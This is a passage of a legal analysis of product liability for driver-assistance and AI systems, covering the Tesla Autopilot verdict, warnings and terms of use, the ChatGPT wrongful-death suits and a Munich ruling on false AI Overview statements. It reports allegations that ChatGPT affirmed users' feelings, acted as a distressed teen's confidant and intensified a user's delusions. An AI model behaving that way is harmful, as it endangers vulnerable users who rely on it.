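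Federal safety investigators had warned about both problems. After a 2016 Autopilot death, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommended in 2017 that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to detect inattention. It sent the recommendations to six companies, including Tesla, which did not respond. The NTSB investigates accidents but cannot order carmakers to change their products. By 2019, General Motors had limited its Super Cruise system to suitable roads (geofencing). The plaintiffs' experts said Ford had also set such a limit, but Tesla replied that only General Motors had one at the time.

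### Tesla's defence

Tesla asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to end the case before trial. It had considerable evidence that McGee was at fault. McGee had told the emergency operator, "Oh my God, I wasn't looking." He testified that he knew Autopilot did not make the car self-driving and that stopping at stop signs was his job. He could have seen the junction clearly from at least 1,000 feet away if he had looked up. Even the plaintiffs' experts agreed that an attentive driver would have avoided the crash, and that in the last five seconds McGee was better placed than Tesla to prevent it.

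Tesla also relied on the SAE's guidance that the driver of a Level 2 car decides when and where to use its features. It argued that the plaintiffs were calling Autopilot defective for not stopping drivers from being irresponsible. Tesla said Super Cruise needed stricter limits than Autopilot because it lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. It also said that its emergency braking systems could deal with a vehicle ahead in the same lane, but not with the side of a parked one. It had an expert test a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo from the same model year to show that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash.

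Tesla's best argument was about causation. Drivers of every kind of car look at their phones, and people run the stop sign on Card Sound Road without Autopilot. A geofence would not have stopped McGee from speeding or reaching for his phone. Both of the plaintiffs' experts conceded that he might have done the same in an ordinary car. One of them, Mary Cummings, who specialises in the safety of autonomous systems, knew of no study showing that drivers with Autopilot reach for dropped objects more often than other drivers.

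### Why the design claim went to a jury

In June 2025, Judge Bloom of the district court ruled that the plaintiffs had enough evidence for a jury to decide whether Autopilot was defective. The judge did not find that it was, because at that stage a judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find for the plaintiffs, and has to draw reasonable inferences in their favour.

Alan Moore, a forensic engineer and the plaintiffs' other main expert, argued that Autopilot was defective because Tesla could easily have limited its misuse and chose not to, not merely because people could misuse it. Bloom found support for this in the car's mapping data, the NTSB's recommendation and General Motors' geofence. She noted that following industry standards is evidence that a product is safe, but not conclusive evidence. She left it to the jury to decide how much it mattered that GM's system, Super Cruise,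 was hands-off.

The plaintiffs also attacked how the car checked that the driver was paying attention. Tesla pointed out that the car had detected McGee's hands on the wheel throughout the last 20 seconds, so faster warnings about missing hands would have made no difference. Bloom saw this as the problem, because McGee had a hand on the wheel while he was looking at the floor. Cummings said a camera pointed at his face would have been much better at noticing this.

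Moore also proposed a longer lockout. He argued that if each one had lasted a week, McGee would either have started paying attention to avoid it or have lost Autopilot much of the time. Moore supported this with what he called an empirical study, which consisted of undocumented conversations with Tesla owners. Bloom agreed that this was not an empirical study but let him testify from experience, partly because Tesla had since introduced a week-long suspension itself. She excluded his opinions on driver training and on the risks of unfinished "beta" software because he had not explained the basis for them.

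Bloom noted that an injury can have several legal causes. McGee's negligence could be one, and a design that encouraged him to rely on the car could be another. If Autopilot had been unavailable on Card Sound Road, he would have been steering the car himself and probably paying more attention. That inference is plausible, but the evidence for it was thin. McGee used Autopilot for between 84% and 91% of his driving time, and the car's records showed how often he was inattentive with it on, but not how attentive he would have been without it.

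### The danger Tesla had to warn about

Florida law doesn't require a warning about a danger that is obvious or that the user already knows about. Tesla argued that every licensed driver knows it is dangerous not to watch the road. Bloom thought this described the danger too broadly, and asked instead whether it was obvious that relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision was dangerous.

Describing the danger that way changed how the evidence looked. McGee testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would keep him in his lane and avoid crashes. A person can accept responsibility for a car and still overestimate what it will do when his attention lapses. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, had found the name Autopilot misleading, and Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had said that cars on Autopilot were already safer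 than human drivers. McGee did not think Musk's claims had influenced his purchase, but that did not affect whether the danger was obvious, because the test is what a reasonable person would have understood. The plaintiffs also cited a survey that Tesla had commissioned in Germany, in which 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. The survey also suggests that most drivers were not confused on this point.

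Tesla also argued that McGee had not read the warnings he already had. In Florida, someone who never read a warning usually cannot base a claim on its wording, unless the manufacturer's own fault kept them from reading it. The plaintiffs replied that the manual was available only on the car's touchscreen, and Cummings noted that McGee did not know he could open it there. The plaintiffs also argued that the car's alerts were too weak to keep a driver's attention, a claim that did not depend on whether McGee had read the manual.

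The warning claim went to trial with the design claim. Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation (Fortune, 2025) but allowed the plaintiffs to seek punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim.

### The verdict and the appeal

On August 1, 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla liable, assigning 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It put the total loss at about $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, so Tesla owes about $243 million. Law360 reported $329 million because it included McGee's share, and called the verdict the first to find Autopilot defective.

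Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, arguing that the expert evidence was unreliable and that the design theories failed as a matter of law. She refused on February 20, 2026. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, she ruled that the evidence "more than supported" the jury's findings and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. On July 9, 2026, the attorneys general of those three states filed a brief supporting Tesla. They asked the court to enter judgment for Tesla or order a new trial and, if it upheld liability, to remove or reduce the punitive damages. They argued mainly that excessive punitive damages deter useful innovation. A bill in the Florida Senate would have limited the liability of companies that make driver-assistance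 systems, but it died in committee in March 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), records a business brief also dated July 9 and lists the appeal as pending. The Eleventh Circuit does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

Whatever the court decides, *Benavides* will bind few other courts. *Benavides v. Tesla*, a commentary by the defence law firm WSHB, notes that Bloom's rulings relied heavily on Florida precedent. Tesla would have more arguments available in a state that requires proof of an alternative design, at least about the brakes.

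### The juries that found for Tesla

Two California juries rejected claims over Autopilot in 2023. In April, a Los Angeles jury found for Tesla in a suit by Justine Hsu, whose Model S had swerved into a kerb in 2019 with Autopilot on. Tesla argued that its manual warned against using Autopilot on city streets, where she had been driving. Jurors told Reuters afterwards that Tesla had made clear the car did not drive itself. In October, a jury in Riverside County considered the death of Micah Lee, whose Model 3 had left a highway at 65 miles per hour and hit a tree. The jury decided by nine votes to three that the car had no manufacturing defect. Tesla had argued that Lee had been drinking and that it was unclear whether Autopilot was on.

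Lee's crash provides little evidence about geofencing, because he was on the type of road Tesla intended for Autopilot. Hsu's case is much closer to *Benavides*, since both drivers used Autopilot on a road the manual excluded. But Hsu sought damages for the result of her own decision to ignore the manual, while Benavides Leon and Angulo were standing beside a parked car and could not have been alerted by any warning to McGee. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes *Benavides* as the first of these cases in which the victim was a third party. The Miami jury also heard about 23 lockouts and a competitor's geofence. It is impossible to say which of these differences mattered most.

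Tesla usually settles, so there may not be many more verdicts to compare. In September 2026, a Chinese technology news site reported that Tesla had settled a suit over a 2023 California crash in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a parked fire engine, killing the driver (IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026)). The case settled before reaching a jury, and the terms are confidential.

### Detecting a misuse and allowing it

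*Benavides* suggests more generally that a developer that can detect use outside its system's stated limits, and lets it continue, is in a weaker position than one that cannot detect it. The developer's records make the misuse easy to foresee. They also make a safeguard cheaper, because the developer only has to act on information it already has. And if the system keeps working on a road or a patient it was not intended for, the user may reasonably infer that the use is acceptable.

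The sepsis tool fits this description. Hospital records contain a date of birth, so the software could have recognised a child as easily as the Tesla recognised a rural road. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers is in a similar position if it can see that thousands of people ask about drug doses, even though its terms of use exclude medical advice. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download can foresee some misuse in general terms, but it usually cannot see what people do with the model, and it cannot shut the model off when misuse begins.

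Detection also has technical limits. A system can detect a change in age or road type from the data it receives, but not pure concept shift, where the correct output changes while the inputs look the same. No automatic safeguard covers every kind of distribution shift, so developers could not meet a court's demand for one.

Detecting a misuse does not always justify blocking it. Refusing to start Autosteer on a rural road is safe, but shutting it off suddenly mid-bend may not be. A strict age limit of 18 would deny an adult-sized 17-year-old a warning that might well be accurate. Developers have milder options, such as an on-screen message, a confirmation step or a suspension after repeated violations. Courts can compare all of these under the risk-utility test, so a developer that rejects a complete block still has to explain why it did not choose something milder.

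One objection is that developers might avoid keeping records of misuse if those records help plaintiffs. The law reduces this incentive by holding manufacturers to what a reasonable manufacturer would have known. The NTSB's recommendation and General Motors' geofence would have counted against Tesla even if its cars had recorded nothing. Some incentive remains, because without the logs the jury would not have heard of 23 lockouts. A developer may also be tempted to withhold the records it has. Electrek reports that the trial judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations. Tesla had told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, and an outside researcher then recovered them.

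### Whether developers become insurers of careless users

The most thorough criticism of the verdict is the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the business federation filed with three other trade associations. The Chamber argues that the verdict makes manufacturers insurers of everyone who misuses their products. It reasons that after any accident a lawyer can think of some feature that might have prevented it, and that jurors used to today's cars will judge an old design by what has since become normal. The Chamber adds that Tesla would have been safer from liability if it had offered no driver assistance, although such systems could save thousands of lives.

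This overstates the law. An insurer pays when a loss occurs, whether or not the policyholder could have prevented it, but the plaintiffs in *Benavides* had to prove that there was a defect and that it contributed to the crash. Florida courts have repeatedly said that a manufacturer is not an insurer, and the makers of the keyboard spray in *Grieco* paid nothing. Even in *Benavides*, the jury assigned two-thirds of the fault to the driver.

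The complaint about hindsight is weak against the geofence, though it has more force against some of the plaintiffs' other proposals. The NTSB had recommended such limits two years before the crash, General Motors was selling a car with them, and Tesla's manual identified the roads to exclude. Tesla also could not easily argue that a geofence would have led to more deaths by removing a useful feature from rural roads, since it was telling drivers not to use Autosteer there.

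Automatic braking is different because neither of the plaintiffs' experts identified a 2019 car that would have stopped for the side of a parked vehicle in the dark. The Chamber also notes that more sensitive brakes can react to hazards that aren't there and cause rear-end collisions. Under Florida's consumer-expectations test, however, the jury could find the car defective because buyers expected it to stop, even if no carmaker knew how to build one that would. A state statute requires courts to judge a design by the technical knowledge of its time, which limits this risk but may not remove it, so the Chamber's worry is reasonable here. The division of fault does not show how much weight the jurors gave the brakes relative to the geofence.

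The Chamber is also right that Tesla would probably have faced no claim if McGee had dropped his phone in a car without Autopilot. But a feature that takes over part of the driving can change how people drive. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot invited more confidence than its controls on drivers justified. It is fair to ask a company that creates a new risk of inattention to take reasonable steps against it. The size of that risk remains uncertain, given that the plaintiffs' own expert could cite no study comparing drivers with and without Autopilot.

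The punitive damages are the most vulnerable part of the judgment. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve them. Florida sets a very high standard, which one leading case describes as a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter. Bloom thought that a reasonable jury could find reckless disregard. But four months earlier, Kuntz (2025) held for a Florida appeals court that the family of Jeremy Banner, another driver using Autopilot, had not shown the level of negligence that punitive damages require in their suit over his death. According to the Chamber, that court relied on Tesla's compliance with industry standards and its repeated warnings. Federal courts normally follow a state's appeals courts on questions of state law unless they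 have good reason to think that the state's supreme court would disagree.

The amount of punitive damages is also in dispute. Florida generally limits them to three times the compensatory damages. Bloom applied the limit to the full $129 million, allowing up to $387 million. The Chamber would apply it to Tesla's share of $42.57 million, allowing up to $127.71 million. It cites a 2023 tobacco case in which the Florida Supreme Court compared a punitive award with the smaller, fault-adjusted sum. If the Eleventh Circuit agrees with the Chamber on this point alone, Tesla would still be liable for the crash but would owe about $170 million instead of $243 million.

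## When a warning or terms of use shifts responsibility

The developer of the sepsis tool stated that it was for adults but did not stop hospitals from using it on children. Developers rely on such statements because they cost far less than a redesign and can shift a loss to the hospital, doctor or driver who disregarded them. In American law, a warning has this effect only if it is adequate, which depends largely on who was likely to read it and how they could have acted on it.

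### What makes a warning adequate

Under section 2(c) of the Third Restatement, a product is defective if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving them out made the product not reasonably safe. The Restatement has no formula for what is reasonable, so a jury usually decides.

A warning should say specifically what can go wrong, how serious it would be and how to avoid it. Someone who reads "use with care" on a bathroom cleaner does not learn that mixing it with bleach releases a poisonous gas.

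A warning also has to reach a person who can act on it. A hospital's purchasing committee may read the sepsis tool's manual, but the nurse sees only whether the tool has flagged a patient. A manufacturer can sometimes rely on a buyer to pass a warning on, and a special rule covers warnings to experts such as prescribing doctors. Outside that rule, courts consider how serious the danger is, how likely the buyer is to pass the warning on and how easily the manufacturer could have warned the user directly. Software developers can usually warn users directly with little effort. The sepsis tool's developer could have put "not monitored: patient under 18" beside the child's name on the nurse's screen, where it would have been far more prominent than a line in the manual.

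A company's own marketing can undo an otherwise adequate warning. In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis & Co.* (1973), the California Supreme Court held that a jury could find that a drug company's vigorous promotion of an antibiotic had weakened the drug's printed warnings. If the sepsis developer's sales staff had told the hospital that the tool would monitor "every patient", the manual's line about adults would do much less to protect the developer from liability.

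### Obvious dangers and unread warnings

Tesla argued in *Benavides* that it did not have to warn of an obvious danger, and most states have a similar rule. Most people now know that AI systems make mistakes, so a developer probably has no duty to warn of this, and it gains little by doing so. The hospital already knew that prediction software can be wrong, but it may not have known that nobody had tested this product on a child. The Restatement adds that warnings about familiar risks can lead people to skip warnings about unfamiliar ones.

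A person who sues over a missing warning must also prove that an adequate one would have prevented the injury. This is hard to prove because almost anyone who has been hurt will say they would have listened. Many states therefore presume that the user would have read and followed an adequate warning unless the manufacturer shows otherwise. A history of ignoring similar warnings, like George McGee's 23 Autopilot lockouts, would be good evidence against the presumption. New Jersey's highest court acknowledged in *Coffman v. Keene* (1993) that the presumption rests more on public policy than on evidence of how people behave. Federal courts applying California law have declined to use the presumption, which matters because many of the lawsuits over ChatGPT are in California.

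In the sepsis case, the family would have to show that the hospital would have left the tool off in the children's unit if the developer had disclosed that it had no data on children. Minutes of the meeting where the hospital decided to switch the tool on could prove or disprove this.

Someone who never read a warning has trouble challenging its wording, as in *Benavides*, but can still argue that the manufacturer put it where nobody would notice it. In *Johnson v. Johnson Chemical* (1992), a woman set off an insect fogger without putting out a pilot light, and it exploded. She had not read the label, but a New York appeals court let her claim proceed because a more prominent warning might have caught her attention. Users can make a similar argument against terms of use, which companies know few people read.

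### Why a warning does not replace a safer design

Under the 1965 Restatement, a seller could assume that people would read and follow its warnings, and a product that was safe if they did was not defective. The Third Restatement rejects this. According to comment l to section 2, a seller that can reasonably design a risk out of a product should do so if a warning would leave a significant part of the risk in place. Users may miss a warning, forget it or have little reason to obey it.

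The Texas Supreme Court applied this rule in *Uniroyal Goodrich v. Martinez* (1998). A 16-inch tyre exploded and injured a mechanic who was fitting it to a 16.5-inch wheel. A label on the tyre warned against doing this, with a picture of a worker thrown into the air. The court still upheld a finding that the tyre was defective, because competitors already made tyres with a redesigned inner edge that reduced the danger.

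The sepsis developer is in much the same position as the tyre company. It knew about the limit, and an age check would have enforced it more reliably than a warning in a manual. The warning would give the developer a better defence in a state that still follows the 1965 approach.

Comment l applies only where a reasonable safer design exists. A developer that cannot block a failure automatically, as with pure concept shift, can still describe the changes likely to cause it and tell customers to compare the tool's predictions with what happens to their patients.

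### Two notices to the same hospital

Suppose the sepsis tool came with the notice "outputs may be inaccurate". This is true in the children's unit, but also in the adult ward, where the tool works well. A hospital that acted on the notice would have to switch the tool off everywhere or have staff check every patient as if the tool did not exist. Most hospitals would sensibly do neither, so the notice would not change how they use the tool.

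Now suppose the developer had written: "Not validated in patients under 18. In a small test on children, sensitivity fell from 85% to 60%." A children's unit that sees 40 cases of sepsis a year can work out that the tool would miss 16 of them, compared with 6 at 85% sensitivity. The hospital can then leave the tool off, use it alongside the nurses' existing checks, or run its own test first. It can also tell its nurses that the absence of a flag is weak evidence that a child doesn't have sepsis.

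The developer should also state how many cases it tested, because a figure based on only 20 would be very imprecise. If the developer had no data on children, the honest notice would be "not validated in patients under 18." That is less useful than a measured decline in performance, but a hospital can still learn from it which test to run before relying on the tool.

The specific notice would shift much more of the responsibility. A hospital that read it and switched the tool on anyway could hardly say it did not know the risk. However, the notice would also prove that the developer had measured the problem, and the family would ask why the developer let the tool accept children's records when it knew the tool missed 40% of septic children.

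A model card's warnings may not reach everyone who relies on a general-purpose model. A company that builds a medical product on someone else's model may read the model card closely, but the hospital that buys the product may never see it. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) also predicts that plaintiffs will seek model cards and safety evaluations as evidence. A developer might respond by writing less down, but it would then lose the notices most likely to protect it.

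### Failures that emerge after release

A developer may first learn of a weakness years after selling a product. Section 10 of the Third Restatement requires a warning after the sale if a reasonable seller would give one. Four conditions must hold:

- The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
- The seller can identify the people to warn, and can reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk.
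- The seller can get a warning to them effectively, and they can act on it.
- The risk is great enough to justify the cost of warning them.

This duty can arise even if the product was not defective when sold. If two hospitals report in the tool's third year that it has missed sepsis in children, the developer can no longer rely on what it knew in the first year. Not every state accepts the rule, and some limit it to defects that existed at the time of sale.

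The conditions are hard to meet for a lawnmower that has changed hands three times, because the manufacturer may not know who owns it. They are much easier to meet for licensed software, because the developer knows its customers and can show them a warning on screen within a day. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download has no list of its users, and may be able to do little more than post a notice on the download page.

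The awareness condition can cause disputes. A developer in Epic's position could argue that its customers already had the information because the 2021 study of its first sepsis model was public. But some organisations that kept using that version may never have heard of the study, while others may have known about it and found the model useful anyway. A developer that wants to rely on its customers' knowledge would be safer sending them the study.

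Section 10 does not generally require manufacturers to monitor their products for problems after sale, because this would be too expensive for most of them. Makers of drugs and medical devices are an exception. Expense is a weaker objection for a company that runs an AI system on its own servers, since it may receive evidence of failures in its normal operations. It may also be supplying the system anew each month. If a court treated each new subscription or model update as a new sale, the developer would have to warn users based on what it knew on that date, even in a state that rejects section 10.

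A duty to warn doesn't include a duty to repair. Under section 11, a seller has to recall a product only if the government orders it to or it has volunteered to. In California, however, a jury can find a manufacturer negligent for failing to recall or refit a dangerous product.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Companies sell general-purpose models for almost any task but exclude some uses in their terms. The leading dispute over whether such terms protect the developer concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their claims include defective design and failure to warn, under both strict liability and negligence, according to MLex's litigation tracker, *Artificial Intelligence*.

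The Raines allege that ChatGPT became their son's "confidant and therapist" and that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm. They say the company could have ended the conversations, directed him to help or sent his messages to a human reviewer. They add that OpenAI already used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

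In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied causing the death and pleaded that any harm resulted at least partly from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. It cited its terms, which required users under 18 to have a parent's permission and prohibited using the service for self-harm or getting around its safety measures. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that his difficulties had begun years before he used it.

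The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response disturbing. He said OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" and had ignored the family's evidence about rushed testing and weakened rules on discussing self-harm.

OpenAI's terms are hard to reconcile with its claim that the use was unforeseeable, since prohibiting a use suggests that the company had thought of the danger. Defendants routinely plead every available defence at this stage, so OpenAI may have made the claim more from caution than conviction. Under California's standard jury instruction, misuse is a complete defence only if it happened after the product left the defendant's possession and was so extraordinary that the defendant could not reasonably have foreseen it. ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers, so in that sense it never leaves the company's possession. If OpenAI proves only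 foreseeable misuse, it can expect at most a reduction in damages.

The repeated suggestions to seek help are better evidence for OpenAI than its terms, because they reached the person at risk at the moment of danger. The Raines can reply, much as the plaintiff did in *Stevens*, that the company undercut its own warning, since on their account the same system kept talking to Adam as a confidant. A jury would have to read the conversations as a whole to decide between these positions.

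On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer. That limit is specific enough for a parent or school to act on. ChatGPT's standing notice that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information concerns factual errors and doesn't mention this weakness. The failure-to-warn claim may therefore depend on when OpenAI learned of the weakness and whom it told.

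The design claim is harder to assess than an age check in a hospital, partly because cutting off a distressed teenager could also do harm. Also, no particular line of code produces a particular answer, and National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the usual search for an alternative design may not work well for generative models. This is less of a problem for features outside the model, such as age verification or an alert to parents. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. The Raines may be able to cite them, because California courts have allowed plaintiffs in strict liability cases to use such later improvements as evidence since *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974).

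### The coordinated California cases

More families sued in the following months. Plaintiffs in seven cases asked to have a single California judge handle their suits together with *Raine*. OpenAI supported the request and Matthew Raine opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy granted it on February 3 in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), which covers twelve cases under the number JCCP 5431. The order paused all twelve cases, including any challenges to the complaints, until a coordinating judge took over.

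Coordinating the cases avoids conflicting rulings and duplicated work. The seven plaintiffs argued that their cases involve the same design features, such as a memory that stores intimate details, a human-like manner and a tendency to affirm whatever the user feels. They also allege that these features cause dependency and that OpenAI failed to warn consumers about it. A ruling on what OpenAI had to disclose about these features could affect every case in the group, but whether a better warning would have changed the outcome will still differ from user to user.

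In October 2026, Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits in San Francisco, including one over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. His father's case was among those still before the court on December 1, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on OpenAI's misuse defence or tried any of the coordinated cases.

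### A German ruling on users who can check

A court in Munich has considered a related defence, that users know they should verify what an AI system produces. Google had to answer for false statements it made to users about a business, not for a defective product, and the court applied German law on reputation. In *Raine*, by contrast, OpenAI is answering for harm to a user.

When people typed the name of a Munich publishing group's online shop into Google, the search engine suggested adding the German word for "scam". Anyone who accepted the suggestion saw an AI Overview, a summary that Google generates above its search results. It began with "Yes", described the group's supposed subscription traps and advised customers what to do. Google's system had apparently confused the group with unrelated companies. One source it cited, a law firm's article, did not mention the group.

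In LG München I (2026), a judgment of May 28, Google argued that sensible users could see from the links that the overview relied on other people's websites, and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that users could check the links, but held that the chance to disprove a statement does not normally excuse the person who makes it. German courts already take this view of newspaper front pages, because many people read only the headline. The overview was complete in itself and carried no notice that it might be unreliable, so users had no reason to look further. The court added that the feature would lose much of its usefulness if everyone had to check every link.

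This reasoning also applies to the notice "outputs may be inaccurate". A company that advertises a product as saving people work cannot easily argue that they should have done the work anyway. Google's defence would have been stronger if it had marked the particular claim as doubtful.

The court did not decide what a prominent disclaimer would have achieved. It also considered, but did not decide, whether Google should have to check an overview only after someone complains, because the publishers had complained by email and then through Google's online form, and Google had still not compared the summary with its sources. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual. The court treated the overview as Google's own statement, so Google did not get the protections that search engines have for other people's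 content.

The ruling has limited reach. It is an interim injunction that forbids Google from repeating most of the statements, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation, and it awards no damages. Google was set to appeal, according to Jacqueline So's *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (2026). Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court found for Google in a trademark dispute over overviews that recommended cheaper imitations of branded perfumes. In that case, every statement had a matching search result. The two decisions are compatible, according to the law firm SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), because the Munich overview went well beyond its sources.

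An American court gave disclaimers much more weight in *Walters v. OpenAI*. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had seen warnings about errors and soon worked out that the story was untrue. The judge reasoned that a reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact. The ruling also had other grounds, including a lack of evidence that OpenAI had been negligent. And the case involved one sceptical journalist, whereas the Munich court was considering ordinary search engine users.

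### People who never agreed to the terms

Terms of use can give real notice of a limit. If a hospital's lawyers negotiated a clause restricting a tool to adults, the hospital knows about the restriction, and a court can fairly hold the hospital to it. A consumer who clicked "accept" on a long document has formally agreed to it but may have learned nothing from it.

Even a clear agreement has limited effect on a claim for personal injury. Under section 18 of the Third Restatement, a seller of a new product cannot use a disclaimer or waiver to defeat an otherwise valid product liability claim for harm to a person. In California, a minor can also cancel most contracts, and if the minor dies, the heirs or personal representative can cancel them. OpenAI could still cite its terms as evidence that it warned Adam Raine or that he misused the service, but it would have difficulty enforcing them as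 a contract against his parents.

An injured stranger is in a stronger position, because a contract binds only those who agree to it. The child in the sepsis case accepted no licence. The contract between the developer and the hospital may settle which of the two ultimately pays, but it cannot take away the child's claim against either. A disclaimer can still affect a stranger indirectly, as it did in *Walters* by changing what the reader would believe about the plaintiff.

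One of the twelve coordinated cases involves such a stranger. Suzanne Adams, 83, of Connecticut, was killed in August 2025 by her son, who then killed himself. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and directed them at her (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's agreement with her son gives the company no contractual defence against her estate, but it can still argue that he alone caused her death. A related suit is also going ahead in federal court. In April 2026 a judge refused to dismiss or pause it, because the state proceedings would not resolve every claim (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

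Warning the user does little good when the user is the source of the danger. Seven suits over a February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, accuse OpenAI of failing to report the attacker to the authorities after it had flagged her account for "gun violence activity and planning" (Michigan Public, 2026). In the suit over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI has argued that it could not have known the attacker's plans and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A duty to warn others about a user differs from a manufacturer's duty to describe its product's risks. American courts usually require someone to protect others from a third person's violence only if a special relationship exists, such as that between a therapist and a patient. Whether running a chatbot creates such a relationship is a new question, and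 a company cannot settle it through its terms of use.

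## When an expert stands between the developer and the person harmed

Neither the child in the sepsis case nor her parents saw the tool's screen, so a warning from the developer could protect her only if someone at the hospital read it and acted on it. Under the learned intermediary rule in American law, the maker of a prescription drug or device has to warn the doctor rather than the patient. If courts extend the rule to AI, a developer that clearly tells clinicians about its tool's limits will have met its duty to warn, even if the clinicians ignore the warning.

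### Where the rule comes from

The name comes from *Sterling Drug v. Cornish*, a 1966 federal appeals court decision. Maxine Cornish had taken the arthritis drug Aralen every day for about four years, and it had permanently damaged her eyesight. According to the opinion, which appears in Go Syfert's *Sterling Drug, Inc., a Corp. v. Maxine F. Cornish*, the manufacturer added this risk to its product card in 1960, but there was evidence that doctors did not regularly consult these cards. The company did not write to every doctor until January 1963, the month after Cornish stopped taking the drug.

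The manufacturer argued that it had no duty to warn about a reaction that affects only a few unusually sensitive people. Some courts had accepted this argument for goods sold in shops, because buyers who don't know they are sensitive gain little from a label. But Cornish had a doctor, "a learned intermediary between the purchaser and the manufacturer", who could have watched for early symptoms if warned. Manufacturers now rely on this phrase as a defense, but it was originally used to explain why one was liable. The manufacturer also blamed her doctors for not keeping up with the medical literature. The court answered that a company that does not make reasonable efforts to warn doctors cannot escape liability by pointing to their conduct.

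If a developer has reason to think that clinicians do not read model cards, reporting a weakness only in an updated model card may put it in the same position as the maker of Aralen.

Section 6(d) of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of the Law of Torts* (1998) states the modern rule. The manufacturer must give reasonable warnings to the prescriber and to other health-care providers who are in a position to reduce the risk. It must warn the patient directly if it knows, or has reason to know, that those providers will not be in that position.

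Section 6(c) also makes design claims much harder to win. A prescription product has a defective design only if reasonable providers who knew its risks and benefits would not prescribe it to any class of patients. A sepsis tool that helps adults would easily pass this test, with or without an age check, so the family would lose what is otherwise its best argument. Courts have not been enthusiastic about this part of the Restatement, and Nebraska's highest court rejected it in *Freeman v. Hoffman-La Roche* (2000). The section applies only to prescription products, so it does not cover consumer chatbots.

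### What the doctor was told, and what the doctor knew

*Himes v. Somatics, LLC* (Groban, 2024), a unanimous decision of the California Supreme Court, explains that if the manufacturer adequately warned the doctor and the doctor did not tell the patient, the patient has a claim against the doctor but not the manufacturer. The manufacturer also has no duty to warn of risks that the medical community already knows. If the warning was inadequate, the patient can sue the manufacturer for negligence or under strict liability, but must still prove that the inadequate warning caused the injury. The patient usually cannot prove this if their doctor already knew of the risk, because a better warning would have made no difference.

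A doctor gave Michelle Himes electroconvulsive therapy 26 times for severe depression, after at least nine drugs had failed to help her. She said she had heard only about short-term memory loss, and that the treatment left her with permanent memory loss and brain damage. Somatics, which made the device, cited her doctor's testimony that he would have recommended the treatment even with a stronger warning. A federal trial judge ruled for Somatics on that basis.

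The California Supreme Court disagreed. A patient can also prove causation by showing that the doctor would have passed on the stronger warning, and that a prudent person in the patient's position would then have declined the treatment. The test is demanding, since this prudent person must refuse even though the doctor still recommends the treatment. Steven Boranian, who writes for a defence-side blog, complains that plaintiffs are already trying to stretch the decision.

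*Himes* helps patients who had a choice to make. Hospitals do not normally ask parents whether they want sepsis software running on their child's record, so the ruling does little for the family in the sepsis case. The developer might also argue that nobody at the hospital read its warnings. The *Himes* court expressly left open whether a doctor's failure to read the manufacturer's material breaks the chain of causation.

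### Four assumptions and three exceptions

Judge John Minor Wisdom gave the classic justification for the rule in *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974). A doctor's choice of drug, he wrote, is an "individualized medical judgment bottomed on a knowledge of both patient and palliative". This is true only if the doctor understands the product's risks, controls access to it, judges independently whether to use it and knows the patient. Courts have made exceptions when one of these conditions was missing.

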